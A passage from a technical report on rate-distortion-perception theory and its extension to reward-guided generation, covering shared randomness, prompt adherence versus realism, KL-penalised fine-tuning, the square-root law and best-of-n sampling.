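Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a random point on a circle of radius 1, which the sender must describe in one bit. The reconstruction must also be equally likely to lie anywhere on the circle. With private randomness, the best scheme cuts the circle into two fixed halves. The sender names the half that contains the point, and the receiver picks a random point on that half. The average squared error is $2 - 8/\pi^2$, about 1.19. With shared randomness, the sender and receiver cut the circle at a random angle they both know, and the receiver outputs the midpoint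 of the named half. Because the cut is random, the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere on the circle. The error falls to $2 - 4/\pi$, about 0.73. Without the realism requirement, the error would be about 0.59, exactly half that of the private scheme.

*Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory for the Quadratic Wasserstein Space* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this doubling is general for squared error. As in restoration, the lowest error under perfect realism is $D^* + (P^*)^2$, where $P^*$ is the distance between the natural distribution and the distribution of the least-squares estimates. Without shared randomness, each message has only one least-squares estimate. Suppose the distribution of these estimates were closer to the natural distribution than $\sqrt{D(R)}$. The sender could then use the pairing that achieves this distance as a code, sending for each original the message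 of the estimate paired with it. This code's error would be below $D(R)$, which is impossible by the definition of $D(R)$. So $(P^*)^2$ is at least $D(R)$, and the total is at least $2D(R)$. If the sender uses the most accurate code, the receiver reaches this bound by posterior sampling.

In restoration, marginal realism usually adds less error than this. The noisy number $Y = X + N$ from the earlier example carries half a bit about $X$, yet the stretched estimate $Y/\sqrt2$ has perfect realism at an error of 0.586 instead of 1, even over long sequences. The error is lower because the noise in $Y$ provides random variation, which the estimate can use in place of shared randomness to fill out its distribution. A message of only half a bit per number has no room for this variation.

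A small amount of shared randomness goes a long way. For perfect sequence-level realism with $C$ shared random bits per number, the formula of Qu and colleagues for a Gaussian source of variance 1 becomes

$$D = 2 - 2\sqrt{\left(1-2^{-2R}\right)\left(1-2^{-2(R+C)}\right)}.$$

At a rate of 1 bit, the error is 0.5 with no shared random bits, 0.323 with one and 0.282 with two, and it approaches 0.268 as the number of shared bits grows. With unlimited shared randomness, the tradeoff is no worse for sequence-level realism than for symbol-level realism.

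None of this arises in classical compression. Wagner (2022) explains in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that if only the average error counts, the two sides can find the random outcome with the lowest error and use it every time. But fixing the random outcome changes the distribution of the outputs, and therefore their realism. Wagner also proves that accepting almost perfect realism, measured by total variation, saves nothing in the long run. A receiver can turn an almost perfect code into a perfect one by occasionally replacing an output that occurs too often with one that occurs too rarely. This needs no extra bits, and the added error shrinks to zero as the imperfection does.

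Some practical systems share randomness by giving the sender and receiver the same seed for a random number generator. Yang and Mandt describe how this works with diffusion models. Both sides generate the same list of random candidates, and the sender transmits the position of a suitable one. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the amount of information conveyed, so these systems send the information in small pieces.

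The various demands for realism can be put in order. For the same rate and the same shared randomness,

$$D_{\text{symbol}} \le D_{\text{sequence}} \le D_{\text{conditional}},$$

where the conditional version compares originals and reconstructions separately for each message. Chen and Khisti state this ordering for distances based on optimal transport, such as the squared Wasserstein-2 distance. With squared error, that distance and no shared randomness, the last two are equal. Conditional realism is then no more expensive than sequence-level realism, because posterior sampling is already the best way to achieve both.

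Context known to both the sender and the receiver, such as an earlier video frame, can also provide shared randomness. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off with Strong Realism Constraints* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) shows that this works when the output only has to look natural by itself. It fails when the output and the context have to look natural together, because the receiver can no longer use the context as an arbitrary source of random bits.

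### Realism judged from a limited number of outputs

Sequence-level realism is a strict standard that no human observer could check. People notice a blurred face at once, but they couldn't tell photographs drawn from all of nature from photographs drawn from a fixed collection of astronomical size. A second paper by the same researchers, Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, therefore replaces the distance between distributions with a critic. A critic is a function $\delta$ that gives each output $x$ a score for how unnatural it is, subject to

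$$\sum_x p(x)\,2^{\delta(x)} \le 1.$$

This condition limits false alarms, because a natural output scores $k$ or more with probability at most $2^{-k}$. For coin flips, one critic might count the heads, and another might measure the longest run of heads, which tends to be too short when people invent the sequence. Hamdi and colleagues combine all critics that a computer program could implement into one universal critic. An output that scores low on the universal critic can't score very high on any of the others. No program can compute the universal critic exactly, but the compression scheme never has to run it.

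They prove that a code without any randomness can satisfy this critic and still reach the rate-distortion-perception function. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a long list of sequences drawn at random from the natural distribution, so each entry looks natural. The sender then transmits the position of one close to the original. The theorem covers sources with finitely many symbols, but if the Gaussian example behaves the same way, the error at 1 bit falls from 0.5 to 0.268 without any shared randomness.

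Even if the critic inspects a batch of outputs, shared randomness remains unnecessary unless the batch grows exponentially with the length of the sequences. For sequences of 100 numbers at 1 bit each, the list has $2^{100}$ entries, and a critic looking for repeated outputs would have to see about $2^{50}$ outputs, roughly a quadrillion. Hamdi and colleagues suggest that this is why engineers have not noticed a need for large amounts of shared randomness.

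However, their batches contain reconstructions of different originals. An observer who can submit the same input twice needs only two outputs to see that a generator always gives the same answer. Limited samples therefore make marginal realism much easier to satisfy, but an observer can still detect a lack of variety for a single prompt.

### Prompts as short messages

A prompt resembles a very low-rate message. *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision* (Gong and Gong, 2026) estimated the information in captions of different lengths and compared it with a learned code for 256-by-256-pixel images. The paper measured information in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

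| Description | Information in nats | Share of the image code |
|---|---|---|
| Caption of 8 words | 30 | 1.2% |
| Caption of 45 words | 150 | 6% |
| Caption of 180 words | 525 | 21% |
| Full image code | about 2,500 | 100% |

A text-to-image model must supply everything the prompt doesn't specify, and even a 180-word caption leaves most of the information in the code unspecified.

Suppose someone has a particular picture in mind and describes it in a prompt. The theory then applies directly, with the imagined picture as the original and the prompt as the message. As in restoration, the answer with the lowest squared error is a blurred average of the pictures that fit the prompt, and a natural picture drawn at random from them has twice that error. Fewer pictures fit a more specific prompt, so both errors fall. The conflict should therefore be largest for vague prompts and shrink as prompts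 become more detailed, although the second error remains twice the first.

Shared randomness rarely helps here, because people usually write the prompt without knowing what the model's random numbers will produce. Someone who generates four pictures and keeps the one closest to what they wanted does use it a little, but choosing among four conveys at most two more bits.

*Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) found that image diversity fell as prompts got longer in every model tested. The study compared long prompts with versions cut to their first sentence or first three sentences, generating images from six random seeds for each version. It measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. Lower diversity is not in itself a loss of realism, since natural pictures that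 match a detailed description also resemble each other more.

*The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2025) studies realism by comparing real images with images generated from captions of varying detail. More complex prompts brought the generated images closer to the distribution of real ones, but reduced both diversity and consistency with the prompt. The compression analogy would predict the smaller gap in realism, but the paper's toy experiment suggests a different cause.

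In that experiment, four clusters of points stood for white dogs, black dogs, white cats and black cats. A model trained only on these specific labels then had to respond to the general prompt "cat", which required mixing black and white cats in proportions it had never learned. Without guidance, a common technique that exaggerates the prompt's influence on the output, the model's KL divergence from the true distribution was 1.20. With a guidance strength of 3, it rose to 23.78 because the model placed its samples between the two clusters, where there was hardly any data. Guidance helped in the opposite test, where a model trained on general labels responded to "black dog". The divergence fell from 1.51 to 0.93 at the same guidance strength.

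These losses come from the model and the way it generates samples. A generator that reproduced the natural distribution for every prompt would have no gap in realism at any prompt length. Zhang and colleagues also found that a language model can supply part of the missing detail by expanding a short prompt into many detailed ones. In real image models, this raised diversity, sometimes above that of the real images, though more of the generated images fell outside the range of real data. The larger gap for vague prompts is therefore weak evidence for a fundamental limit.

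The analogy has two further weaknesses. First, the theorems describe the best possible message of a given length, but people don't write prompts to minimise pixel error. Gong and Gong prove that minimising pixel error can conflict completely with conveying the caption. In their example, the picture consists of two independent Gaussian numbers, $A$ with a large variance and $B$ with a small one, and the caption states only whether $B$ is positive. An optimal code for squared error uses its first bits only to describe $A$, so the first half of the code can contain no information about the caption.

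For example, let the variances be 100 and 1. With no information, the squared error is 101. An optimal code using one bit per picture reduces it to 26, but the one-bit caption reduces it only to 100.4. In photographs, overall brightness and broad areas of colour are like $A$, because they account for much of the pixel error but captions rarely mention them.

Gong and Gong also measured the effect in real images by training two codes that ordered information differently. At a quarter of the full length, the code that put caption information first held about three times as much of it as the code that minimised pixel error. Its PSNR was 2.8 decibels lower, so its squared error was nearly twice as large. Realism was about the same (FID 2.1 against 2.3), so only accuracy was worse. The length of a prompt therefore doesn't determine how large the conflict is. The factor of two for posterior sampling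 still applies, because it holds for any input, however inefficient.

The second, more serious weakness is that the theorems measure error against a true original, which a request for "a photo of four giraffes" usually lacks. If all photographs of four giraffes count as equally correct, a natural one chosen at random has no error and perfect realism. The conflict then disappears, even for vague prompts, where it should be largest according to the compression analogy.

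## Do the theorems still hold when the goal is a learned score?

The theorems on restoration define error relative to an original, and a request for four giraffes has no original. This difference matters less than it seems, because a restoration method has only the damaged input to work from. Its choice of output can therefore affect only the average error over all the originals that might have produced that input.

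### From distortion to reward

For a given input $y$, the expected error of an output $\hat x$ is

$$c(y,\hat x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(X,\hat x) \mid Y=y\right].$$

The estimate and the original are independent given the input, so a method's distortion is the average of this cost over its inputs and outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] = \mathbb{E}[c(Y,\hat X)].$$

The original no longer appears on the right-hand side because the cost already averages over it. Blau and Michaeli use this step to prove their first theorem. Freirich and colleagues use it to turn perfect marginal realism into a transport problem, in which $c(y,\hat x)$ is the cost of pairing an input with an output.

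In the earlier example, the three values $-1$, $0$ and $1$ are equally likely and the input is 0.5. The expected squared error is 0.58 for the output 0, 1.04 for 1 and 2.11 for $-1$. It is 0.51 for the least-squares estimate, 0.27. Anyone who had the expected error of every possible output could pick the best one without knowing that there was an original.

A reward model gives the same kind of list, with a number for every pair of prompt and output. If the damaged picture is the prompt and the reward is $-c$, minimising distortion is the same as maximising average reward. Restoration under a realism constraint is therefore a special case of maximising a reward under a realism constraint.

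If an input leaves only one possible original, restoration involves no conflict, because a perfect copy has zero error. With a learned reward, the conflict can remain even when a prompt is so detailed that only one natural picture fits it, because the reward model may give a higher score to an oversaturated version of that picture.

### The adherence-realism function

From here on, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the output, as in the definition of adherence $A(q)$. The adherence-realism function gives the highest average reward any generator can reach while staying within a distance $P$ of the natural distribution:

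$$A^*(P) = \max_{q(y\mid x)} \left\{\, A(q) \;:\; d(p,q) \le P \,\right\}$$

This function is new to this report and is modelled on the distortion-perception function. The distance $d$ can compare outputs pooled over all prompts, which gives a marginal version, or it can be computed for each prompt and then averaged, which gives a conditional version. In compression, *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff Based on the Conditional-Distribution Perception Measure* (2024) similarly averages divergences between conditional distributions.

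Like the distortion-perception function, this one can't get worse as $P$ grows, and Blau and Michaeli's coin toss, applied here to rewards, gives its shape. Let a biased coin decide whether the best generator at distance $P_1$ (with probability $\lambda$) or the best at distance $P_2$ answers each prompt. The mixture's adherence is exactly the weighted average of theirs, because adherence is an average. If the distance is convex, $A^*$ is therefore concave:

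$$A^*\bigl(\lambda P_1 + (1-\lambda)P_2\bigr) \;\ge\; \lambda A^*(P_1) + (1-\lambda)A^*(P_2).$$

Concavity means that each further step of the same size away from the natural distribution raises the best possible score by at most as much as the step before. If the first 0.1 of distance raises it by 0.05, the next 0.1 can raise it by at most 0.05.

The proof holds for any scorer that stays fixed and grades each output separately, including a neural network, an object detector or a very poor proxy for human judgement. It also requires the distance to be convex. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is convex, but the Wasserstein-2 distance itself generally isn't.

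As in restoration, the theorem gives the shape of the tradeoff curve but not its height. The curve can be flat, in which case there is no conflict. The reward determines whether there is a conflict and how large it is.

### Which formulas survive

Freirich and colleagues' quadratic curve carries over exactly to one family of rewards. Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance from the output to a target $t(x)$, which can be any function of the prompt:

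$$r(x,y) = -\|y - t(x)\|^2$$

Let $P^*$ be the Wasserstein-2 distance between the natural distribution and the distribution of the targets. If both have finite variance, then under marginal realism

$$A^*(P) = -\bigl[(P^*-P)_+\bigr]^2.$$

The published proof covers the case where the target is the least-squares estimate, but neither its lower bound on the error nor its optimal method depends on where the target came from. The bound requires only the triangle inequality, and the method only averages the target with a natural output.

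Some real scorers are close to this form. CLIP, a network often used to check whether a picture matches a caption, turns the two into vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1 and reports their cosine similarity. This equals $1 - \tfrac12\|u-v\|^2$, so the caption's vector acts as the target. If we measure both distances on these vectors instead of on pixels, the average score can't exceed $1 - \tfrac12[(P^*-P)_+]^2$. When $P$ is above zero, the score may not reach this limit, because there may be no picture whose vector lies at the required point between the caption's vector and a natural photograph's.

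The factor-of-two bound from restoration does not carry over to learned scores. It holds in restoration because the least-squares estimate is the average of the possible originals and so can't be too far from them. An arbitrary target need not be close to natural outputs. Suppose the outputs a reward model scores highest are distributed like natural pictures, except that each is brighter by the same amount, a distance $s$ in pixel space. Then $P^* = s$, and requiring perfect realism lowers the best average reward from 0 to $-s^2$. Since $s$ can be arbitrarily large, the loss has no upper bound.

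For general rewards, the curve isn't quadratic either. With total variation and a single prompt, the solution comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a field that asks how large an average loss could become if the true distribution differed slightly from the estimated one. With a reward in place of the loss, this is the same problem as finding $A^*(P)$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) solves it in closed form by moving probability to the outcome with the highest score. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that for small distances the probability comes from the lowest-scoring outcome, and the gain is a straight line:

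$$A^*(P) = A(p) + P\,\bigl(r_{\max} - r_{\min}\bigr)$$

For example, suppose the natural outputs for a prompt score 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the natural average is 0.6. With the first 0.1 of distance, the generator can replace every output that scores 0 with one that scores 1, which raises the average to 0.7. After that, it can only replace outputs that score 0.5, so the same distance raises the average half as much, and reaching an average of 1 takes another 0.6 of distance.

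If only one output has the top score, all the moved probability goes to that output, and the generator returns it repeatedly. Spreading the probability over many near-perfect outputs would move the generator just as far from its starting distribution but earn slightly less reward. A generator can therefore lose variety even when it is exactly at the limit. Using a KL divergence gives a smoother solution. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives that the best generator then reweights its starting distribution by the exponential of the reward. Fine-tuning with a drift penalty is based on this solution.

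### When realism costs nothing

For each prompt $x$, let $T(x)$ be the set of outputs with the highest reward for that prompt. A generator has the highest possible adherence if its output is always in $T(x)$. Realism requires no loss of adherence if some perfectly realistic generator meets this condition.

Under marginal realism, this requires sharing out the natural outputs among the prompts so that every prompt receives only outputs from its own top-scoring set. The shares must use up the whole natural distribution, with nothing left over. Koperberg (2022), in *Couplings and Matchings*, proves a finite version of Strassen's theorem that says exactly when such a sharing exists. Write $w(U)$ for the share of prompts in a group $U$, and $p(T(U))$ for the natural probability of all outputs that are top-scoring for at least one prompt in the group. Then the sharing is possible if and only if

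$$w(U) \le p(T(U)) \quad \text{for every group of prompts } U.$$

For any group of prompts, the outputs acceptable for at least one of them must occur naturally at least as often as the prompts do. This is a weighted version of the condition in Hall's marriage theorem, which determines when everyone in one group can marry an acceptable partner from another. For continuous outputs, *Optimal measure transportation with respect to non-traditional costs* (2021) notes that the corresponding condition is always necessary, and is sufficient if the set of acceptable pairs is closed.

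The condition can fail simply because people request different things from what photographers take pictures of. If 10% of prompts ask for giraffes but only 1% of photographs show one, a model that follows every prompt will show giraffes too often. Its pooled outputs will be at least 0.09 in total variation from the photographs, even if every giraffe picture is a genuine photograph. This mismatch can therefore cause part of the conflict between following instructions and marginal realism.

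Koperberg also covers the case where the condition fails. Let $\delta$ be the largest shortage $w(U) - p(T(U))$ over all groups of prompts $U$, or 0 if there is no shortage. Then at most a share $1-\delta$ of the prompts can receive a top-scoring output from the natural outputs, and some way of distributing those outputs achieves this maximum.

For a pass-or-fail scorer, such as GenEval's check for the right objects, this leads to the whole curve. The following derivation is not from a published source. Let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and suppose that every prompt has at least one output that passes. With marginal realism in total variation,

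$$A^*_{\text{marginal}}(P) = 1 - (\delta - P)_+.$$

A generator at distance $P$ can increase the supply of any group of outputs by at most $P$, so the shortage is still at least $\delta - P$. A generator can reach this limit by starting with the best sharing of natural outputs and replacing failing outputs with passing ones until it reaches distance $P$.

Conditional realism is much stricter. At $P = 0$ there is no choice left, because the generator must copy the natural distribution for each prompt, and its adherence equals the adherence of natural outputs. Perfect conditional realism is therefore free only if the natural outputs for each prompt already earn the highest score. With a pass-or-fail scorer and total variation averaged over prompts, the curve is

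$$A^*_{\text{conditional}}(P) = \min\bigl(1,\; A(p) + P\bigr),$$

because each unit of distance can turn at most one unit of probability from fail to pass. Both curves rise with a slope of 1 until they reach perfect adherence, but they start at different heights.

The giraffe prompt meets this condition if every natural photograph with that caption shows four giraffes and the detector recognises all four. The condition fails if a caption is imprecise or the detector makes an error.

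A learned reward with finely graded scores almost never gives every natural output for a prompt exactly the same score, as that condition requires. The marginal condition is nearly as hard to meet, because such a reward usually has a single highest-scoring output for each prompt, and that output may not be natural. Some conflict is therefore almost certain, but it may be tiny. If natural outputs can be distributed among prompts so that each prompt receives only outputs within $\varepsilon$ of its highest score, perfect marginal realism lowers adherence by at most $\varepsilon$.

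A large gap isn't necessarily a real loss either. A strange picture may get the highest score only because of an error in the reward model, and a user would lose nothing by giving up that score. The theorem applies to such a reward as it does to any other, so it can prove that the conflict is unavoidable for a given scorer without showing that people who want natural pictures must accept worse instruction-following.

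### Two prompts and two outputs

A simple example, constructed for this report, shows the difference between the two kinds of realism. Two prompts, $A$ and $B$, are equally likely, and the only possible outputs are $a$ and $b$. The reward is 1 if the output matches the prompt ($a$ for $A$, $b$ for $B$) and 0 otherwise. Natural outputs match prompt $A$ 80% of the time but prompt $B$ only 40% of the time, perhaps because people caption pictures carelessly.

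Natural adherence is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, which is 0.6. Pooled over both prompts, 70% of natural outputs are $a$ and 30% are $b$. Half the prompts are $B$, so full adherence requires half the outputs to be $b$. This is 0.2 more than the natural share, so the shortage $\delta$ is 0.2.

The best generator with perfect marginal realism answers $A$ with $a$ every time and $B$ with $b$ 60% of the time. Its pooled outputs are 70% $a$ and 30% $b$, but its adherence is only 0.8. A generator with an adherence of 1 has to produce $a$ and $b$ equally often, which gives it a marginal distance of 0.2.

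| Generator | Matches for $A$ | Matches for $B$ | Adherence | Marginal TV | Average conditional TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of natural outputs | 80% | 40% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best with perfect marginal realism | 100% | 60% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Always obeys | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Under average conditional TV, every gain above 0.6 reduces realism by an equal amount. The move from 0.6 to 0.8, which didn't reduce marginal realism, now reduces realism by 0.2, as does the move from 0.8 to 1.0. A judge who sees a single output without the prompt can only guess whether it came from the second generator, but is right 60% of the time when also shown the prompt.

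The tradeoff also depends on whether the limit applies to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately. If it applies to each prompt, a limit of 0.2 still allows an adherence of 0.8. But prompt $A$ then has no mismatches left to correct, so further gains come only from $B$, and each requires raising the limit by twice as much as before. Perfect adherence requires a limit of 0.6.

The conditional distance may not measure a loss that anyone would mind. Each output is natural on its own, and the generator differs from natural data only by making fewer mistakes. It makes sense to call this a loss of realism if the aim is to simulate how people caption pictures, but much less sense if the aim is to produce a picture that fits the request.

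Marginal realism also permits much worse behaviour. A generator could give all the $b$ outputs to prompt $A$, which would keep marginal realism perfect but lower adherence to 0.2. *Conditional Perceptual Quality Preserving Image Compression* reports an example with compressed images of handwritten digits. A system trained for marginal realism produced the correct digit less often than one trained only for squared error, by about 7 percentage points on average. A system trained for realism given the digit produced the correct digit more often than the squared-error system, by about 31 points. But it also sent the digit as part of the message, so the improvement doesn't come from the realism condition alone.

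### A classifier as the goal

A published theorem covers one goal other than distortion. In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) consider signals that belong to one of two classes. A method restores a damaged signal, and a fixed classifier then assigns the restored signal to a class. $C(D,P)$ is the lowest error rate any method can reach with distortion at most $D$ and a distance of at most $P$ from the natural distribution. They prove that $C$ never increases with $D$ or $P$, and is convex if the distance is convex.

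This fits the same scheme. The reward for an output is the probability, given the damaged input, that the classifier's label for that output is correct. The method can't see the true class, so the reward averages over it, just as it did over the original picture. The proof also mixes two methods, which works because a fixed classifier's error rate on the mixture is the average of its two error rates. The paper concludes that error rate, distortion and distance can't all be minimal at once, but this is stronger than the theorem, which allows the function to be flat.

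*Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example in which the conflict does occur. The signal is a single number. It belongs to a class centred on $-1$ with probability 0.7, and otherwise to a class centred on $1$. Both classes have variance 1. The damage adds noise of variance 1, and the restoration method multiplies the noisy number by a factor $a$. The best factor is different for each goal. The error values below were calculated for this report from this description.

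| Factor $a$ | Best for | Squared error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Classification | 0.750 | 20.4% |
| 0.67 | Squared error | 0.667 | 20.6% |
| 0.81 | Realism (KL divergence) | 0.728 | 20.9% |

The conflict between classification and realism is only half a percentage point, and more than half of that comes from allowing only multiplication. The classifier assigns every value above 0.42 to the second class, and 26.9% of natural signals lie there. The most accurate labelling of the noisy inputs would put only 23.0% there, so a method with perfect marginal realism has to move another 4% of inputs across the boundary. If it moves the most ambiguous ones, the error rate is 20.6%, which means that perfect realism unavoidably raises the error rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

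Even this small tradeoff depends on the classifier staying fixed. Multiplying the noisy number by a different factor loses no information, so a classifier that adjusted its boundary to match would have an error rate of 20.4% for every factor in the table. The conflict arises because the classifier learned its boundary from clean signals and was then applied to restored ones.

For a classifier that always adapts to the method's outputs, Liu and colleagues prove only that the lowest error rate never increases with $D$ or $P$. They suspect that convexity fails. The coin-toss argument no longer works because mixing two methods can raise such a classifier's error rate. Suppose one method outputs $a$ for the first class and $b$ for the second, while another does the reverse. An adapted classifier makes no errors with either method. If the method is picked by a fair coin toss, both outputs are equally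 likely for both classes, and the classifier is wrong half the time when the classes are equally common. The same problem could arise when developers keep retraining a reward model on the generator's latest outputs, so the concave curve is guaranteed only for a frozen reward.

Wang and colleagues also find that compression can avoid the conflict between classification and realism. For binary and Gaussian sources, they prove that requiring perfect marginal realism doesn't increase the number of bits needed to preserve a given amount of information about the class. In simulations that also fix the distortion at a given level, the conflict returns, and it shrinks as that level falls. They conclude that noise in the input is the decisive factor in restoration, because it makes some distortion unavoidable.

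However, their measure of classification is more lenient than a fixed classifier. It measures how uncertain the true class remains after seeing the output, so an output can score well by revealing the class without depicting it. The model that answers every cat prompt with a dog and every dog prompt with a cat would get a perfect score, since its pictures always reveal what the user asked for. Finding no conflict under this measure is therefore weak evidence that following instructions and marginal realism are compatible.

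## How much drift does each gain in reward require?

Nobody has a formula for the natural distribution, so developers can't compute a model's distance from it. They usually limit drift from the base model instead, which they can compute. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training on reward alone can produce degenerate, repetitive text, and that developers often add a KL penalty to preserve fluency and diversity. With this penalty, the best possible generator has an exact formula.

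### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt, and let $b(y)$ be the base model's probability of output $y$. Fine-tuning with a drift penalty looks for the generator $q$ that maximises

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b),$$

where $\beta$ is the price of one nat of drift. The solution is the exponentially reweighted base model, known as the tilted distribution:

$$q_\beta(y) = \frac{b(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{b}\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right].$$

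To prove this, write out the KL divergence of any generator $q$ from $q_\beta$ and insert the formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_q[r(y)] + \log Z.$$

Rearranging gives

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every generator, and the second is zero only if $q = q_\beta$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and concludes that training with a KL penalty amounts to imitating the tilted distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) adds that the second term is exactly how far any other generator falls short of $q_\beta$.

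For example, suppose the base model's outputs score 0, 0.5 and 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tilted probabilities are 0.03, 0.41 and 0.56. The average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.77, and the drift is 0.16 nats. Tilting doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores.

As $\beta$ falls from infinity towards zero, $q_\beta$ traces the whole reward-drift frontier, from the base model to the highest-scoring outputs. If another generator had a higher average reward than $q_\beta$ with no more drift, its $J$ would be higher too, which the proof rules out. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the same solution for a fixed limit on drift, with $\beta$ set so that the generator's drift equals the limit. The slope of the frontier at each point is $\beta$, so the penalty weight is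 also the extra reward per unit of extra drift at that point.

A generator can reach this frontier without changes to its network. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* tilts the distribution of the random noise an image model starts from, scoring each noise sample by the reward of the picture it produces. The resulting pictures follow the same tilted distribution.

### The square-root law

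Suppose the base model's rewards for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread, a distance $\Delta$ apart, is $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Since tilting changes the outputs only through their rewards, this is also the drift of the outputs. Solving for the gain $\Delta$ at a drift of $K$ nats gives

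$$\Delta = \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the drift. The last column of the table shows how often the best possible judge, given the prompt and one output, can tell whether the output came from the tuned or the base model.

| Gain in reward | Minimum drift (nats) | Judge's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ | 0.5 | 69% |
| $2\sigma$ | 2 | 84% |
| $3\sigma$ | 4.5 | 93% |

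Small gains are very cheap. A gain of $0.1\sigma$ takes only 0.005 nats.

No generator can beat the formula. Since $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta)$ is never negative, the identity for $J$ limits the gain of any generator with drift $K$ to at most

$$\beta K + \beta\log Z - \mu = \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

This upper bound holds for every $\beta$ and is lowest at $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use essentially this argument in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Mroueh proves the same bound for all rewards whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and stresses that a better algorithm can't exceed it.

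Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. Aouad and colleagues report that in earlier work by Gao and colleagues, performance first rose with the square root of the drift, then stalled or declined because the reward model measured the true goal imperfectly. In Aouad and colleagues' own experiments, optimising a reward closely resembled picking from a series of independent Gaussian draws.

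The law fails for heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme scores are much more common than under a Gaussian. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the average reward can grow without limit, however small the permitted drift. Suppose a base output scores above $R$ with probability $e^{-\sqrt R}$. A generator could copy the base model but replace one output in 1,000 with one that scores above 10,000. Its drift would be at most $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$ nats, but its average reward would rise by about 10. Replacing one output in 10,000 with one that scores above a million would raise the average by about 100 with the same limit on drift.

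Almost every output in this example is unchanged, so the higher average hardly reflects better instruction-following. Zhang and colleagues note that widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The square-root law is therefore a reasonable guide for those models on such prompts, but not in every case.

### Keeping the best of several outputs

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no training, and its drift is easy to calculate if scores never tie. Rank each output by the fraction $u$ of base outputs that score lower. For the base model, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The drift is therefore

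$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For Gaussian rewards, the expected maximum of $n$ draws gives the gain, which the table compares with the frontier.

| $n$ | Drift (nats) | Gain | Largest possible gain at that drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | $1.03\sigma$ | $1.13\sigma$ |
| 16 | 1.84 | $1.77\sigma$ | $1.92\sigma$ |

Best-of-$n$ thus achieves more than 90% of the possible gain in both cases, which fits Monteiro Paes and colleagues' finding that it comes close to the frontier. Its practical drawback is that every answer takes $n$ attempts.

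Researchers long treated the drift formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, the model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. With 16 draws, the chance of getting only bad ones is 1 in 65,536, so best-of-16 almost always gives the good output. Its true drift is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. The drift never exceeds $\log 2$ for any $n$, because best-of-$n$ can do no more than always give the good output. An experiment that plots reward against the formula would exaggerate the drift in such cases. Beirami and colleagues also prove that, if no two outputs have the same score, the formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice.

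### Pass-or-fail rewards

Many scorers only check whether an output passes, as GenEval does with the objects in a picture. Suppose a share $s$ of the base model's outputs pass. One way to reach a perfect score is to keep generating until an output passes, which takes $1/s$ attempts on average. The result is the base model conditioned on success:

$$q_*(y) = \begin{cases} b(y)/s & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

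Each passing output becomes $1/s$ times as probable as before, where $s$ is the pass rate, so the drift is $\log(1/s)$ nats. The drift is 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 1%. At the 16% pass rate that Zhang and Liu measured on prompts about spatial relations, it is 1.83.

No generator can always pass with less drift. For any generator $q$ whose outputs all pass,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_*) + \log\frac1s,$$

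and the first term on the right is zero only for $q_*$. Dymetman shows that the tilted distribution approaches $q_*$ as the penalty weight falls to zero.
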